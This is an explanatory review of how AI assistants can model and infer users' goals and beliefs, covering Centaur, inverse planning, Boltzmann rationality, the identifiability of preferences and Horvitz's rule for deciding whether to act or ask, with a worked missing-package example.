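**Ontologies** define classes of things and the logical relations between them. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) divides human behaviour into task-oriented, deviating and deceptive. A person's role sets expectations, which their behaviour either confirms or contradicts. In the paper's factory example, a worker and a robot are collecting parts for a kit when the worker skips a bin. If the skip is classed as a deviation, a reasoning program can conclude that any interpretation based on it contradicts what the robot expected. OntoPret uses OWL 2 DL, a logical language in which such a program is guaranteed to reach an answer.

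But the logic does not establish why the worker skipped the bin. The worker may have forgotten it, thought this kit did not need the part, or been saving time, and each cause calls for a different response. Ellis and colleagues discuss all these causes, but they have not yet connected a reasoning system or tested OntoPret at any scale. OntoPret would also have trouble with the missing package. Anyone would expect a user with that error message to ask for a reinstall, so OntoPret would presumably class the request as task-oriented behaviour. Under its rules, such behaviour can only confirm expectations, so nothing would flag the user's false belief.

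**Networks trained on human choices** learn statistical patterns in records of what people did. The leading example is Centaur, which predicts a person's next choice in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

| Kind of model | What it predicts | What it needs | What one can prove from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model of goal-directed action | Likely goals and beliefs, and the actions that would follow from them | A model of the task, lists of possible goals and beliefs, an assumption about how people choose, and a few observed actions | That certain probabilities follow from the assumptions, including zero for anything missing from the lists |
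| Cognitive architecture (ACT-R, Soar) | Steps, errors and, in ACT-R, times | A task model, with settings based on earlier experiments | That the theory excludes certain patterns of behaviour; most other results come from running simulations |
| Ontology (OntoPret) | How an observed action relates to expectations | Expert definitions and many facts about the particular workplace | Whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, and whether they contradict each other |
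| Network trained on human choices (Centaur) | The probability of each possible next choice | Millions of recorded choices and a description of the task in words | Very little about behaviour; researchers have to measure its accuracy |

A proof in these rows, like a proof about any formal model, applies to the user only as far as its assumptions are true. State-machine models, which let designers check every sequence of steps a user might take, have the same limitation.

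### How far Centaur behaves like people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Each record describes in words what a person saw and did, and the researchers trained the model to predict only the person's responses. They added and trained parameters equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's.

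They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with specialised models from cognitive science, each designed for one kind of task. The table shows their results, converted into the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gave to the choices people actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Unmodified Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
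| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Llama came close to those models, which psychologists had built for the purpose, without any training on Psych-101. The specialised model for the slot-machine task did little better than guessing among three options, which would score 33%. Centaur also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, but it typically gave a probability of only 19% to what people did, so most of their behaviour remained unpredicted.

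Predicting someone's next choice from their real history is easier than simulating the person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds suddenly reverse. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice is usually right, because people rarely switch. But if the model plays the task itself, it may keep choosing the losing option indefinitely.

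When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs not at all. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes, Centaur made many more errors than people do. This test was not in Centaur's training data, and a specialised model predicted and simulated people's choices better. The reversal result needs some caution because it compared Centaur's choices with those generated by a standard learning model rather than by people.

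The two groups appear to disagree about another of these experiments, the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not improve over the turns as people's do, and did not show the effect of having more turns. Both findings could be correct, since two players can earn similar totals by making different choices. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment. It describes data generated by models such as Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, but recommends that researchers keep checking such simulators against new human data.

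Accuracy in predicting a user's next choice is relevant to a running assistant, which has a record of what its user has done so far. The designer of an unreleased product has no such record, so they need the simulation to be accurate.

Designers also need simulated users to respond to wording. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task instructions from four experiments, and Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models. It also did so when they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it stayed ahead in two of the four experiments. They conclude that Centaur uses statistical patterns in the choices without really understanding the instructions.

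The instruction to output J is a weaker test than it looks. The text still contained the person's earlier choices, which showed that the person was not following that rule, so a good predictor would have ignored the instruction too. Centaur's predictions also became significantly worse in every altered condition, so they depended partly on what Liu and Ding removed. Still, a designer comparing two versions of a warning should not assume that Centaur's predictions will reflect the difference between them.

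Bowers and colleagues (2025) report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, their tests also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it, but this statistical relationship does not make Centaur itself slow down where a person would.

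Orr and colleagues object that a network like this could learn almost any regular pattern, including patterns that no human memory could produce. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games much better than those of an artificial player (64% against 35%), but Centaur had learned from human data, so the result doesn't show that its design would have stopped it from learning inhuman patterns. Orr and colleagues also point out that people in the original experiments often saw pictures and worked under time limits, while Centaur received a description in words. Nobody had tested whether people would behave the same way when given the written version.

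### Explicit structure or large trained models

Collins and colleagues want an assistant that understands its user, that its user can understand, and that shares an accurate picture of the world with the user. They argue that engineers should build these abilities from explicit models of the person and the world, because abilities that emerge when a system is trained for something else may be brittle.

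The case for an explicit model is strongest when the user is wrong, because the model can keep the user's beliefs separate from the facts. Qwen3-8B failed to separate them in the database example. People can also inspect and edit an explicit model. A programmer who could see "user believes: package missing" in the assistant's record could correct it, but nobody can find that entry among the billions of numbers in a neural network.

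The best counterargument is that no designer can list everything a user might believe, as the request copied from a web forum showed. A large model's training data includes a vast range of human mistakes, and Centaur shows that a model trained on enough behaviour can outperform specialised models on the tasks they were built for. Qwen3-8B's gains on the BASIS culture cases after training on other domains also support the case for trained models.

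Fung and colleagues are closer to this side. They want agents to learn their models of people, but they criticise models that predict the next word or pixel for storing too much detail and missing what planning requires. Thomas Griffiths co-wrote papers on both sides of the debate, the Centaur paper and the one by Collins and colleagues.

A fair trial would give two assistants the same language model and the same access to the user's machine, and add an explicit user model to only one. If both did equally well with mistaken users and with users who were right, the case for explicit models would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if users' real beliefs were regularly missing from the designers' lists of possible beliefs. The case for learned models would be weaker if more data and larger networks kept improving predictions of people's next choices while simulated users still failed to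 adapt or to notice changed instructions. The criticisms of Centaur are early evidence of this kind, but they concern one model, built on a language model from 2024 and trained on data from laboratory tasks, which are very different from asking an assistant for help.

Some researchers now use trained models to produce explicit ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, in which a language model writes a cognitive model as a short, readable program. These programs predicted behaviour at least as well as both Centaur and the best handwritten models. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) explains how researchers can also use Centaur as a target, improving a readable model until it predicts almost as well. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments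 in which Centaur simulated the participants, 25 per experiment. The researchers then compared the theories with ten human experiments and argue that theories developed this way can generalise to people. If they are right, a simulator with the faults that Namazova and colleagues found could still be useful for generating ideas, provided that those ideas are then tested on real people.

GeCCo's results weaken the assumption that a readable model must predict less accurately than an opaque one. A reasonable design for a coding assistant would have a language model propose a few goals and beliefs the user might have and keep them in an explicit list, with a "none of these" entry to cover unexpected beliefs.

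The assistant would still have to fit this model to one person from very little data. Çelikok and colleagues suggest starting from findings in behavioural science or from the behaviour of other users, though they warn that removing names from such data is not enough to protect privacy. Realistic user models can also take a lot of computation. Users also change as they learn. Once someone has explained environments to the programmer, the same request to reinstall a package may mean the package really is missing.

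## Inferring goals and beliefs from what the user does

Inverse planning runs a planning program backwards, from a person's actions to the goals and beliefs that would explain them. An assistant can use it to fit a user model to one person in three steps:

1. List the goals and beliefs the user might have, and give each a starting probability, called the prior.
2. For every entry on the list, estimate how likely a person with that goal and belief would be to take each available action. This probability is the likelihood.
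3. When the user acts, multiply each prior by the likelihood of that action, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The last step is to apply Bayes' rule. The resulting probabilities, called posteriors, become the priors for the user's next action. Ruan and colleagues write the inference in BASIS in the same form. Their prior covers the beliefs that are plausible given the user's observation and request, and their likelihood measures how well a belief explains the rest of the interaction. However, their benchmark doesn't require language models to do the calculation.

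### The missing package, with numbers

The programmer who asked for a reinstall may think that the package is missing or that the installed copy is damaged. Suppose the programmer now clears the package cache, a folder of downloaded files that the installer reuses. Clearing it makes more sense for someone who suspects damage, because the installer might otherwise reuse the same bad file. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

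| What the programmer believes | Prior | Chance of clearing the cache | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The package is absent | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.32 = 0.4375 |
| The installed copy is damaged | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.5625 |

A single action has made "damaged" the more probable belief, but only slightly. The update depends only on the ratio between the two chances, so chances of 0.02 and 0.06 would have given the same posteriors.

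Both beliefs are false, because the package is intact and the wrong environment is active. The calculation estimates only what the programmer thinks, so the assistant still has to inspect the machine. But the estimate helps the assistant decide what to say. A programmer who thinks the package is missing needs to know that it is installed, while one who suspects damage already knows that and needs to know that the copy is intact.

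The result also depends on the list being complete. A programmer might have copied the command from a web forum and run it three times. If the program counts each run as fresh evidence, the posterior for "damaged" rises to 92%. The extra runs make the program more confident in a wrong answer because its list doesn't include the possibility that the programmer copied the command.

### Noisily rational choice

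A designer could estimate chances like 0.2 and 0.6 from records of past users, but most programs calculate them from a rule. The usual one is noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value is how well the action serves the person's goal, given what they believe and what they could do next. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the program computes the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by the total. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random. If one action is worth 1 and the only alternative is worth 0, they pick the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

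Value has no natural unit, so a β of 3 is meaningless without the scale of the values. Doubling every value and halving β gives the same predictions.

With the values held fixed, β controls how much each action shifts the posterior. Suppose the programmer's only alternative to clearing the cache was to reinstall straight away. Doubling β would then change the chances of clearing it from 0.2 and 0.6 to about 0.06 and 0.69, and the posterior for "damaged" would rise from 56% to 83%. Halving the original β would lower the posterior to 41%.

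Designers can estimate β from people whose goals they know. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), which studies systems where a person and a program share control of a movement, fitted β to 1,968 cursor paths with known targets and got 10.0. On 194 other paths, the program identified the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. These conditions are close to ideal for inverse planning. The program had a complete list of targets, and almost every cursor movement reveals something about its target, whereas someone typing commands gives far fewer clues about their goal.

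Another weakness of the rule, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges, is that it can account only for non-systematic deviations from the best action. It can describe a programmer who slips now and then, but not one who makes the same mistake every time because they never think of environments.

### Short plans and failed plans

The value of an action depends on what the person could do afterwards, so a program may have to solve the whole task once for every candidate goal, which is infeasible for large tasks. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) avoids most of this work by assuming that people don't plan everything in advance.

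In one model, a person searches for a plan until a limited budget runs out, then carries out the partial plan that looked most promising. The person searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The budget varies at random around a medium length, because very long plans take too much effort and very short ones are little help.

The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses whose plans predicted that action. It extends a guess's plan only when the person has gone past the end of it or done something the plan didn't cover, so it never has to solve the whole task for every goal. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops unlikely ones and copies likely ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal that looks plausible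 again.

This model lets SIPS infer a person's goal even when their plan fails. In one test game, a player wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one round, the player uses a key on the first door on the way to the blue gem instead of collecting two other keys, and can then never reach the gem. A program that assumed competent planning would rule out the blue gem, because no good plan for getting it starts this way. SIPS infers that the player wanted it, since someone with a small search budget might not have looked far enough ahead. An assistant also needs to distinguish a bad plan from a different goal, because a user whose plan has failed probably still wants what the plan was for.

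Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a noisily rational model that computes the value of actions throughout the task before it starts. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first at the halfway point, and its average computing time per step.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS correct | Older method correct | SIPS time | Older method time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 56% | 42% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
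| Keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 84% | 49% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 s | 1,069 s |

On the gem and server-attack tasks, the older method did no better than guessing because it couldn't finish its calculations. The taxi task is small enough to solve outright, and there the older method was much faster than the newer one. Three quarters of the way through the task, it was also more accurate (92% against 67%).

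Programs generated the behaviour in these tests, and the imperfect examples came from the same kind of planner that SIPS assumes, which gave SIPS an advantage. A smaller check used 30 recordings from each of five people. Three quarters of the way through a recording, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem games and 73% of the word-spelling games. It was less accurate with a simulated player that estimated the distance to the goal very crudely, scoring 43% on word spelling.

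In a pilot study, eight people watched ten games and judged which gem the player wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the inferences of SIPS, but at only 0.51 with those of a noisily rational model that was given the routes in advance. When a player turned back, people and SIPS both inferred that the player wanted a different gem. The noisily rational model's inference changed more slowly, because the model assumes that people undo their own actions fairly often.

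SIPS has since become faster. *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025) reports that SIPS can handle hundreds of possible goals faster than real time. It also reports that CLIPS, which builds on SIPS, assists people much more reliably than language models alone.

Someone still has to supply the rules of the task and a list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reduces the need for a list by having a program propose goals based on what it observes. When a player stacks the letter "i" on "n", for example, the program guesses that the player may be spelling "pink" and tests this guess by inverse planning. *MindZero* (2026) skips the explicit calculation by training a language model to produce likely goals and beliefs and their probabilities. This may suit open-ended conversations better, but the probabilities no longer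 follow from assumptions that a designer can read and check.

### Inferring a memory limit

Computational rationality can explain mistakes that models of noisily rational choice treat as random. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone looking for a lost phone in places that seem irrelevant. The person's memory is faulty, but the search is sensible given what they remember.

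They turn this idea into a formal model. The user keeps a record of past observations, and forgetting can corrupt any part of it at any time. The user then forms a belief by applying Bayes' rule to the corrupted record, and chooses an action by the noisily rational rule, using values that suit both the belief and the user's memory limit. In this model, a user can change their mind just because they have forgotten an earlier observation.

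Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-shaped maze. A simulated user starts in a corridor, can go down to a room to see an object such as a ball, and must then go to whichever arm of the T contains the same object. The memory limit is the probability at each step that the user forgets seeing the object.

- At 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the correct arm.
- At 0.4, it stays in the room to collect more sightings.
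- At 0.7, it sets off, forgets what it saw and goes back to check.
- At 1, it skips the room and guesses.

Skipping the room looks careless, but for a user who will forget the object immediately, looking would be a waste of time.

The assistant sees the maze and the user's moves, but not what the user remembers. It considers a range of possible memory limits and, for each one, simulates several versions of what a user with that limit might remember. It then calculates how likely a user with each version of the memory would be to make the move the user made. The assistant gives more weight to limits that predict the user's moves well, and uses the versions of the memory that go with them to infer what the user probably believes now. This procedure is called nested particle filtering.

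After 100 steps, the estimated memory limit differed from the true one by an average of 0.0087, and 90% of the initial error was gone by step 45. These averages cover 11 memory limits from 0 to 1, with five runs of each. Neighbouring limits were sometimes hard to tell apart. In one example, the assistant hesitated between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on 0.4, the correct value. Both error measures in the paper concern the memory limit, so they don't measure how accurately the assistant tracked the user's belief.

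All the users in the experiment were simulated. They forgot things in exactly the way the assistant assumed, and the assistant knew how the maze worked. Zhu and colleagues accept that their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic users. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can correctly infer a user's memory limit when the rest of its model is correct, but not that it could do so with a real person.

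The assistant was also given the user's goal. Someone who goes back to check the room may have a poor memory, or may have a good one and care a great deal about being right, and knowing the goal rules out the second explanation. SIPS instead infers the goal and assumes that the player sees the maze correctly. The programmer's assistant may be unsure about both what the programmer wants and what the programmer believes.

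### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) present the main objection to inferring what people want from what they do in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which assigns a number to everything the person could do in each situation, and a planner, which turns those numbers into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

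Here are two descriptions of the programmer who keeps reinstalling the package:

- They want the program to run, and choose whatever seems most likely to make it run.
- They want the program to stay broken, and choose whatever seems least likely to keep it broken.

These descriptions predict the same commands in every situation. Nobody would believe the second, but the commands alone give no reason to reject it.

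Watching a person for longer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, which remains even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes it worse than the ambiguity that researchers usually face in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls that problem ill-posed too, since many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. It also describes a proof that observations from suitably different environments can yield a reward function that works in new ones. But such results assume that we already know how the person turns wants into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann leave open.

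Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward function together. Turning the sensible description of the programmer into the perverse one takes only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. Some empty explanations are simpler still, such as that the person's only wish is to do exactly what they do, and that they always succeed.

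An accurate explanation, by contrast, has to spell out people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail makes the explanation longer, so a rule that favours short explanations will tend to select an empty one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are among the simplest possible, and that the perverse explanation is about as complex as the accurate one, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Their claim that the accurate explanation is more complex than the empty ones is a conjecture, supported only by informal arguments.

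The same difficulty affects beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's behaviour determines its internal picture of the world. It considers the range of pictures consistent with that behaviour and aims to work out which actions the agent might take given that range.

Cases where both explanations are believable are more of a problem in practice than the perverse programmer. A programmer who never writes tests may not care about them, or may care but always underestimate how much time the resulting bugs will take up. An assistant could watch this person work for years without finding out which is true, and the programmer needs different help in each case.

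### How much a wrong model matters

An assistant therefore has to make assumptions about how people make mistakes, and some will be false. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which false assumptions are harmless. They count an assumption as harmless if a program that relies on it, given unlimited data, infers a reward function with exactly the same best courses of action as the true one. A stricter version of the test also requires both reward functions to rank all possible courses of action in the same order.

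A program that assumes people always choose perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes noisily rational choice tolerates much more. It correctly identifies the best course of action for anyone who takes every available action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. To rank all courses of action correctly, though, it tolerates only a wrong value of β, which measures how consistently the person favors better actions.

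Under the theorem, the program can make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward function. A program with two fixed hypotheses and one observed action can't do that, which is why doubling β moved the posterior for "damaged" from 56% to 83%.

The programmer doesn't meet even the easier condition, because reinstalling is their most frequent action but not the best one. A noisily rational model that assumes the programmer knows the state of the machine therefore isn't guaranteed to infer the right goal. This is a formal argument for including beliefs among the hypotheses.

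All the standard models fail given a wrong assumption about what actions do or about the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for coming later. The discount rate result surprised Skalse and Abate, since researchers often choose this number somewhat arbitrarily. But their test counts even a slight difference as a complete failure. They expect a nearly correct discount rate to lead to nearly correct conclusions, but do not prove this.

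Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the error can be very large in the worst case. They prove that, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the program's model while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. To construct such a person, they change the probabilities of exactly the actions the program observed and leave very similar actions alone. Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in this way.

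They also prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c is larger when different reward functions would lead to clearly different choices. The result holds only if preferences affect choices in a well-behaved way. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

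Experiments by Hong and colleagues supported the encouraging result. They simulated people who underestimated the role of chance, cared too much about quick rewards or were still learning the task, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed skilled play would misjudge where they were trying to land. Hong and colleagues then trained a program to imitate the players. As they shifted the assumed model step by step from skilled play towards this imitation, the estimate of the intended landing place improved.

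These results don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume from the start that the data identify a single reward function. They admit this is a rather strong assumption. If something else has ruled out the perverse explanations, their work gives good reason to expect a better model of the user to lead to better inferences. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions don't hold could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

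### What can be added to behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard the problem as hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A designer can give an assistant a few of these. The assumption that people who run a program generally want it to work is enough to rule out the perverse programmer.

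Assumptions about people's mistakes can be useful even when they are inexact. In *Human irrationality* (2021), inferences about simulated people were much worse when they assumed noisy rationality but the people had a different kind of bias. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often enough to do much better. For an assistant, recognising that a programmer is forgetful may therefore matter more than measuring exactly how forgetful they are. Hong and colleagues note that the same work also found that a person with a known bias can reveal more about what they want than a person who acts perfectly.

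Computational rationality is one source of such assumptions, though Armstrong and Mindermann were sceptical of it. They thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out and would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Zhu and colleagues avoid the second problem by specifying the task's goal themselves, but this means their method cannot discover the goal.

Researchers can also learn how people make mistakes by watching them pursue known goals. In a simple version of this, the cursor study fitted β to paths with known targets. An assistant can then assume the same pattern of mistakes in people whose goals it doesn't know. This works only if people behave in their own work as they did in the study. They may not, and their mistakes also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error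 assume fixed behaviour, and develops a method for people who are still learning.

The most direct remedy is to ask. The answer to "Do you think the package is missing or damaged?" would separate the two hypotheses far better than another command would, and the program can treat it as one more action. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of programmers who suspect damage would answer "damaged", and that 10% of those who think the package is missing would say the same by mistake. An answer of "damaged" would then raise the posterior for that hypothesis from 56% to 92%. The programmer would have to clear the cache twice more to raise it as much, and those repetitions might only reflect a habit.

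Asking works only if people answer fairly honestly and know their own minds. Behaviour can't confirm this assumption either, since the perverse programmer would give perverse answers too. The assumption is still safe when the question is what somebody thinks is wrong with a package, but it is less safe for questions about what people value because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If an assistant asks the programmer whether they would rather understand environments or just get the program running, the answer may depend on how it asks.

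## Deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing

Once the assistant has a probability for each thing the programmer might believe, it still has to decide whether to act on its best guess, ask a question first, or leave the programmer alone. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research worked out a rule for this choice in the 1990s.

### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrates the rule with LookOut, a program that read the e-mail a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. There are four possible outcomes, since the program may or may not act and the user may or may not want the service. The designer gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. For each option, acting or not acting, the program averages the utilities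 of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It picks the option with the higher average, called its expected utility.

Setting the two averages equal gives the probability above which the program should act:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

The harm is how much worse an unwanted action is than no action, and the benefit is how much better a wanted action is than no action. If an unwanted calendar window does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut should open it only when the probability that the user wants it is above two thirds.

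Asking is a third option, with its own pair of utilities. The ones below are invented.

| LookOut's choice | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With these utilities, LookOut should do nothing below a probability of 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.9, and act above 0.9. If it couldn't ask, it should do nothing below 0.67 and act above that. The option of asking therefore raises the probability needed to act and lowers the probability below which it should do nothing.

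The thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted window does more harm then, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because inaction does more harm. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. The benchmarks for unrequested help described earlier count false alarms and missed needs, but they don't measure how bad each one is, which the rule requires.

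Horvitz also recommends doing less when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user do the rest.

### What Microsoft left out of the Office Assistant

An earlier project by the same group, Lumière, led to a famous product. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet that inferred which of about 40 problems a user was having. Its user model was a Bayesian network, a set of variables with probabilities linking them. The prototype used evidence such as pauses, searches through menus, undone commands and the words of any typed query, and it kept a profile of the user's skills. It also estimated the probability that the user wanted help, and offered help unasked only when that probability passed a threshold the user could adjust. If the user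 ignored the offer, the window closed with a short apology.

Before building it, the researchers had experts in another room watch people use Excel and type advice to them. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and their wrong guesses misled people. Even though people knew the help system was experimental, they took the advice seriously and started trying out whatever features it mentioned. The experts saw this as confirmation and gave more advice in the same direction. An assistant that uses inverse planning can make the same mistake if its likelihoods ignore the effect of its own advice. If it tells a programmer to clear the cache, the programmer will probably do so, whatever they believe about the package.

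In 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character that offered help in Office programs. It covered far more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program. But according to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no profile of the user, did not reason about their competence, and considered only a few recent actions. It also ignored what the user had just been doing when it analysed a typed query.

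A fairly simple set of rules, rather than the Bayesian model, decided when the character came forward with tips. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, his web page about the work, that when his team heard of this plan, they worried it would distract people. The part of the model that interpreted queries did ship, but it ran only when the user asked for help.

Microsoft kept a simplified user model for guessing what help people needed, but dropped the part that judged whether they wanted any. The Office Assistant is therefore poor evidence against user models. It is no evidence for them either, because Horvitz is describing his own group's work, and only a trial of both versions could have shown whether the full prototype would have bothered people less.

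### The missing package, with costs

After the programmer cleared the package cache, the assistant estimated a probability of 0.5625 that the programmer believes the installed copy is damaged, and 0.4375 that the programmer believes the package is absent. The assistant has checked the machine and found that the wrong environment is active, but it still has to choose an explanation. Suppose the explanation that fits the programmer's belief is worth 10. The other is worth −10, because it leaves the false belief in place and the programmer may start deleting things. Asking a question first subtracts 1 from the value.

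- Explaining that the copy is intact is worth 0.5625 × 10 − 0.4375 × 10 = 1.25.
- Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, if the programmer's answer is sure to be accurate.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.

The assistant should ask, because acting straight away would be better only at a probability above 0.95. If the programmer is close to a deadline and a question reduces the payoff by 6, asking is worth 4 and the threshold for acting falls to 0.70. The assistant should still ask at 0.5625.

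Now suppose the assistant's user model is wrong. It assumes that 2% of people who think the package is absent would clear the cache, when the true figure is 20%. The same action then raises its probability for "damaged" to 0.18 / 0.194, or about 0.93.

| | Correct user model | Wrong user model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "damaged" | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Value of acting, as the assistant estimates it | 1.25 | 8.56 |
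| Choice if asking costs 1 (worth 9) | Ask | Ask |
| Choice if asking costs 6 (worth 4) | Ask | Act |
| Value of acting, in fact | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When the penalty for asking is small, the assistant still asks, but by a narrow margin. When the penalty is large, it skips the question and loses 2.75 on average, because the programmers it meets have not changed. Overestimating how consistently people choose the best action has the same effect. Doubling β in the earlier example also pushed the probability above 0.70.

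The calculation so far assumes that programmers always answer accurately. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking is worth 7 under the correct user model, so the assistant still asks when the penalty for asking is 1. Under the wrong model, the answer "missing" would only reduce the assistant's probability for "damaged" from 93% to 59%. The assistant would give the same explanation whatever the programmer said, so it calculates that asking is worth nothing and acts without asking, even when the penalty is small.

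Forcing this assistant to ask wouldn't help, because it would disregard the answer. A rule that the assistant can't do anything irreversible without the user's approval is safer, because it works however confident the assistant is. Watching users act can't rule out every wrong assumption about them, so some protection of this kind is worth having even when the user model looks good.

### Alternatives to a question

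The assistant could also apply a version of Horvitz's advice to do less, by writing that the package is installed and intact but that the program is running in a different environment. This message addresses both beliefs in a few extra words, and is probably better than asking. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) includes answers that cover several interpretations among the options its assistant can choose from. The assistant also receives numbers for how heavily its choices are penalised, so that it can learn to change its behaviour when those numbers change. Combined answers work less well for actions, since an assistant can't both delete a file and keep it.

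Sometimes it is better to guess and let the user correct a mistake than to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in its decision rule. In the programmer's case, suppose a wrong explanation reduces the value by only 2, because the programmer says at once that it missed the point and then gets the right one. Acting first is then worth 10 − 0.4375 × 2 = 9.125, slightly more than the 9 for asking. But this works only if the user notices the mistake. When Huang and colleagues left constraints out of their agents' instructions, the finished work looked fine but violated those constraints.

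The method, called REVOIR, replaces the fixed list of beliefs with guesses from a language model:

1. The model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It simulates how the user would answer a possible question under each guess.
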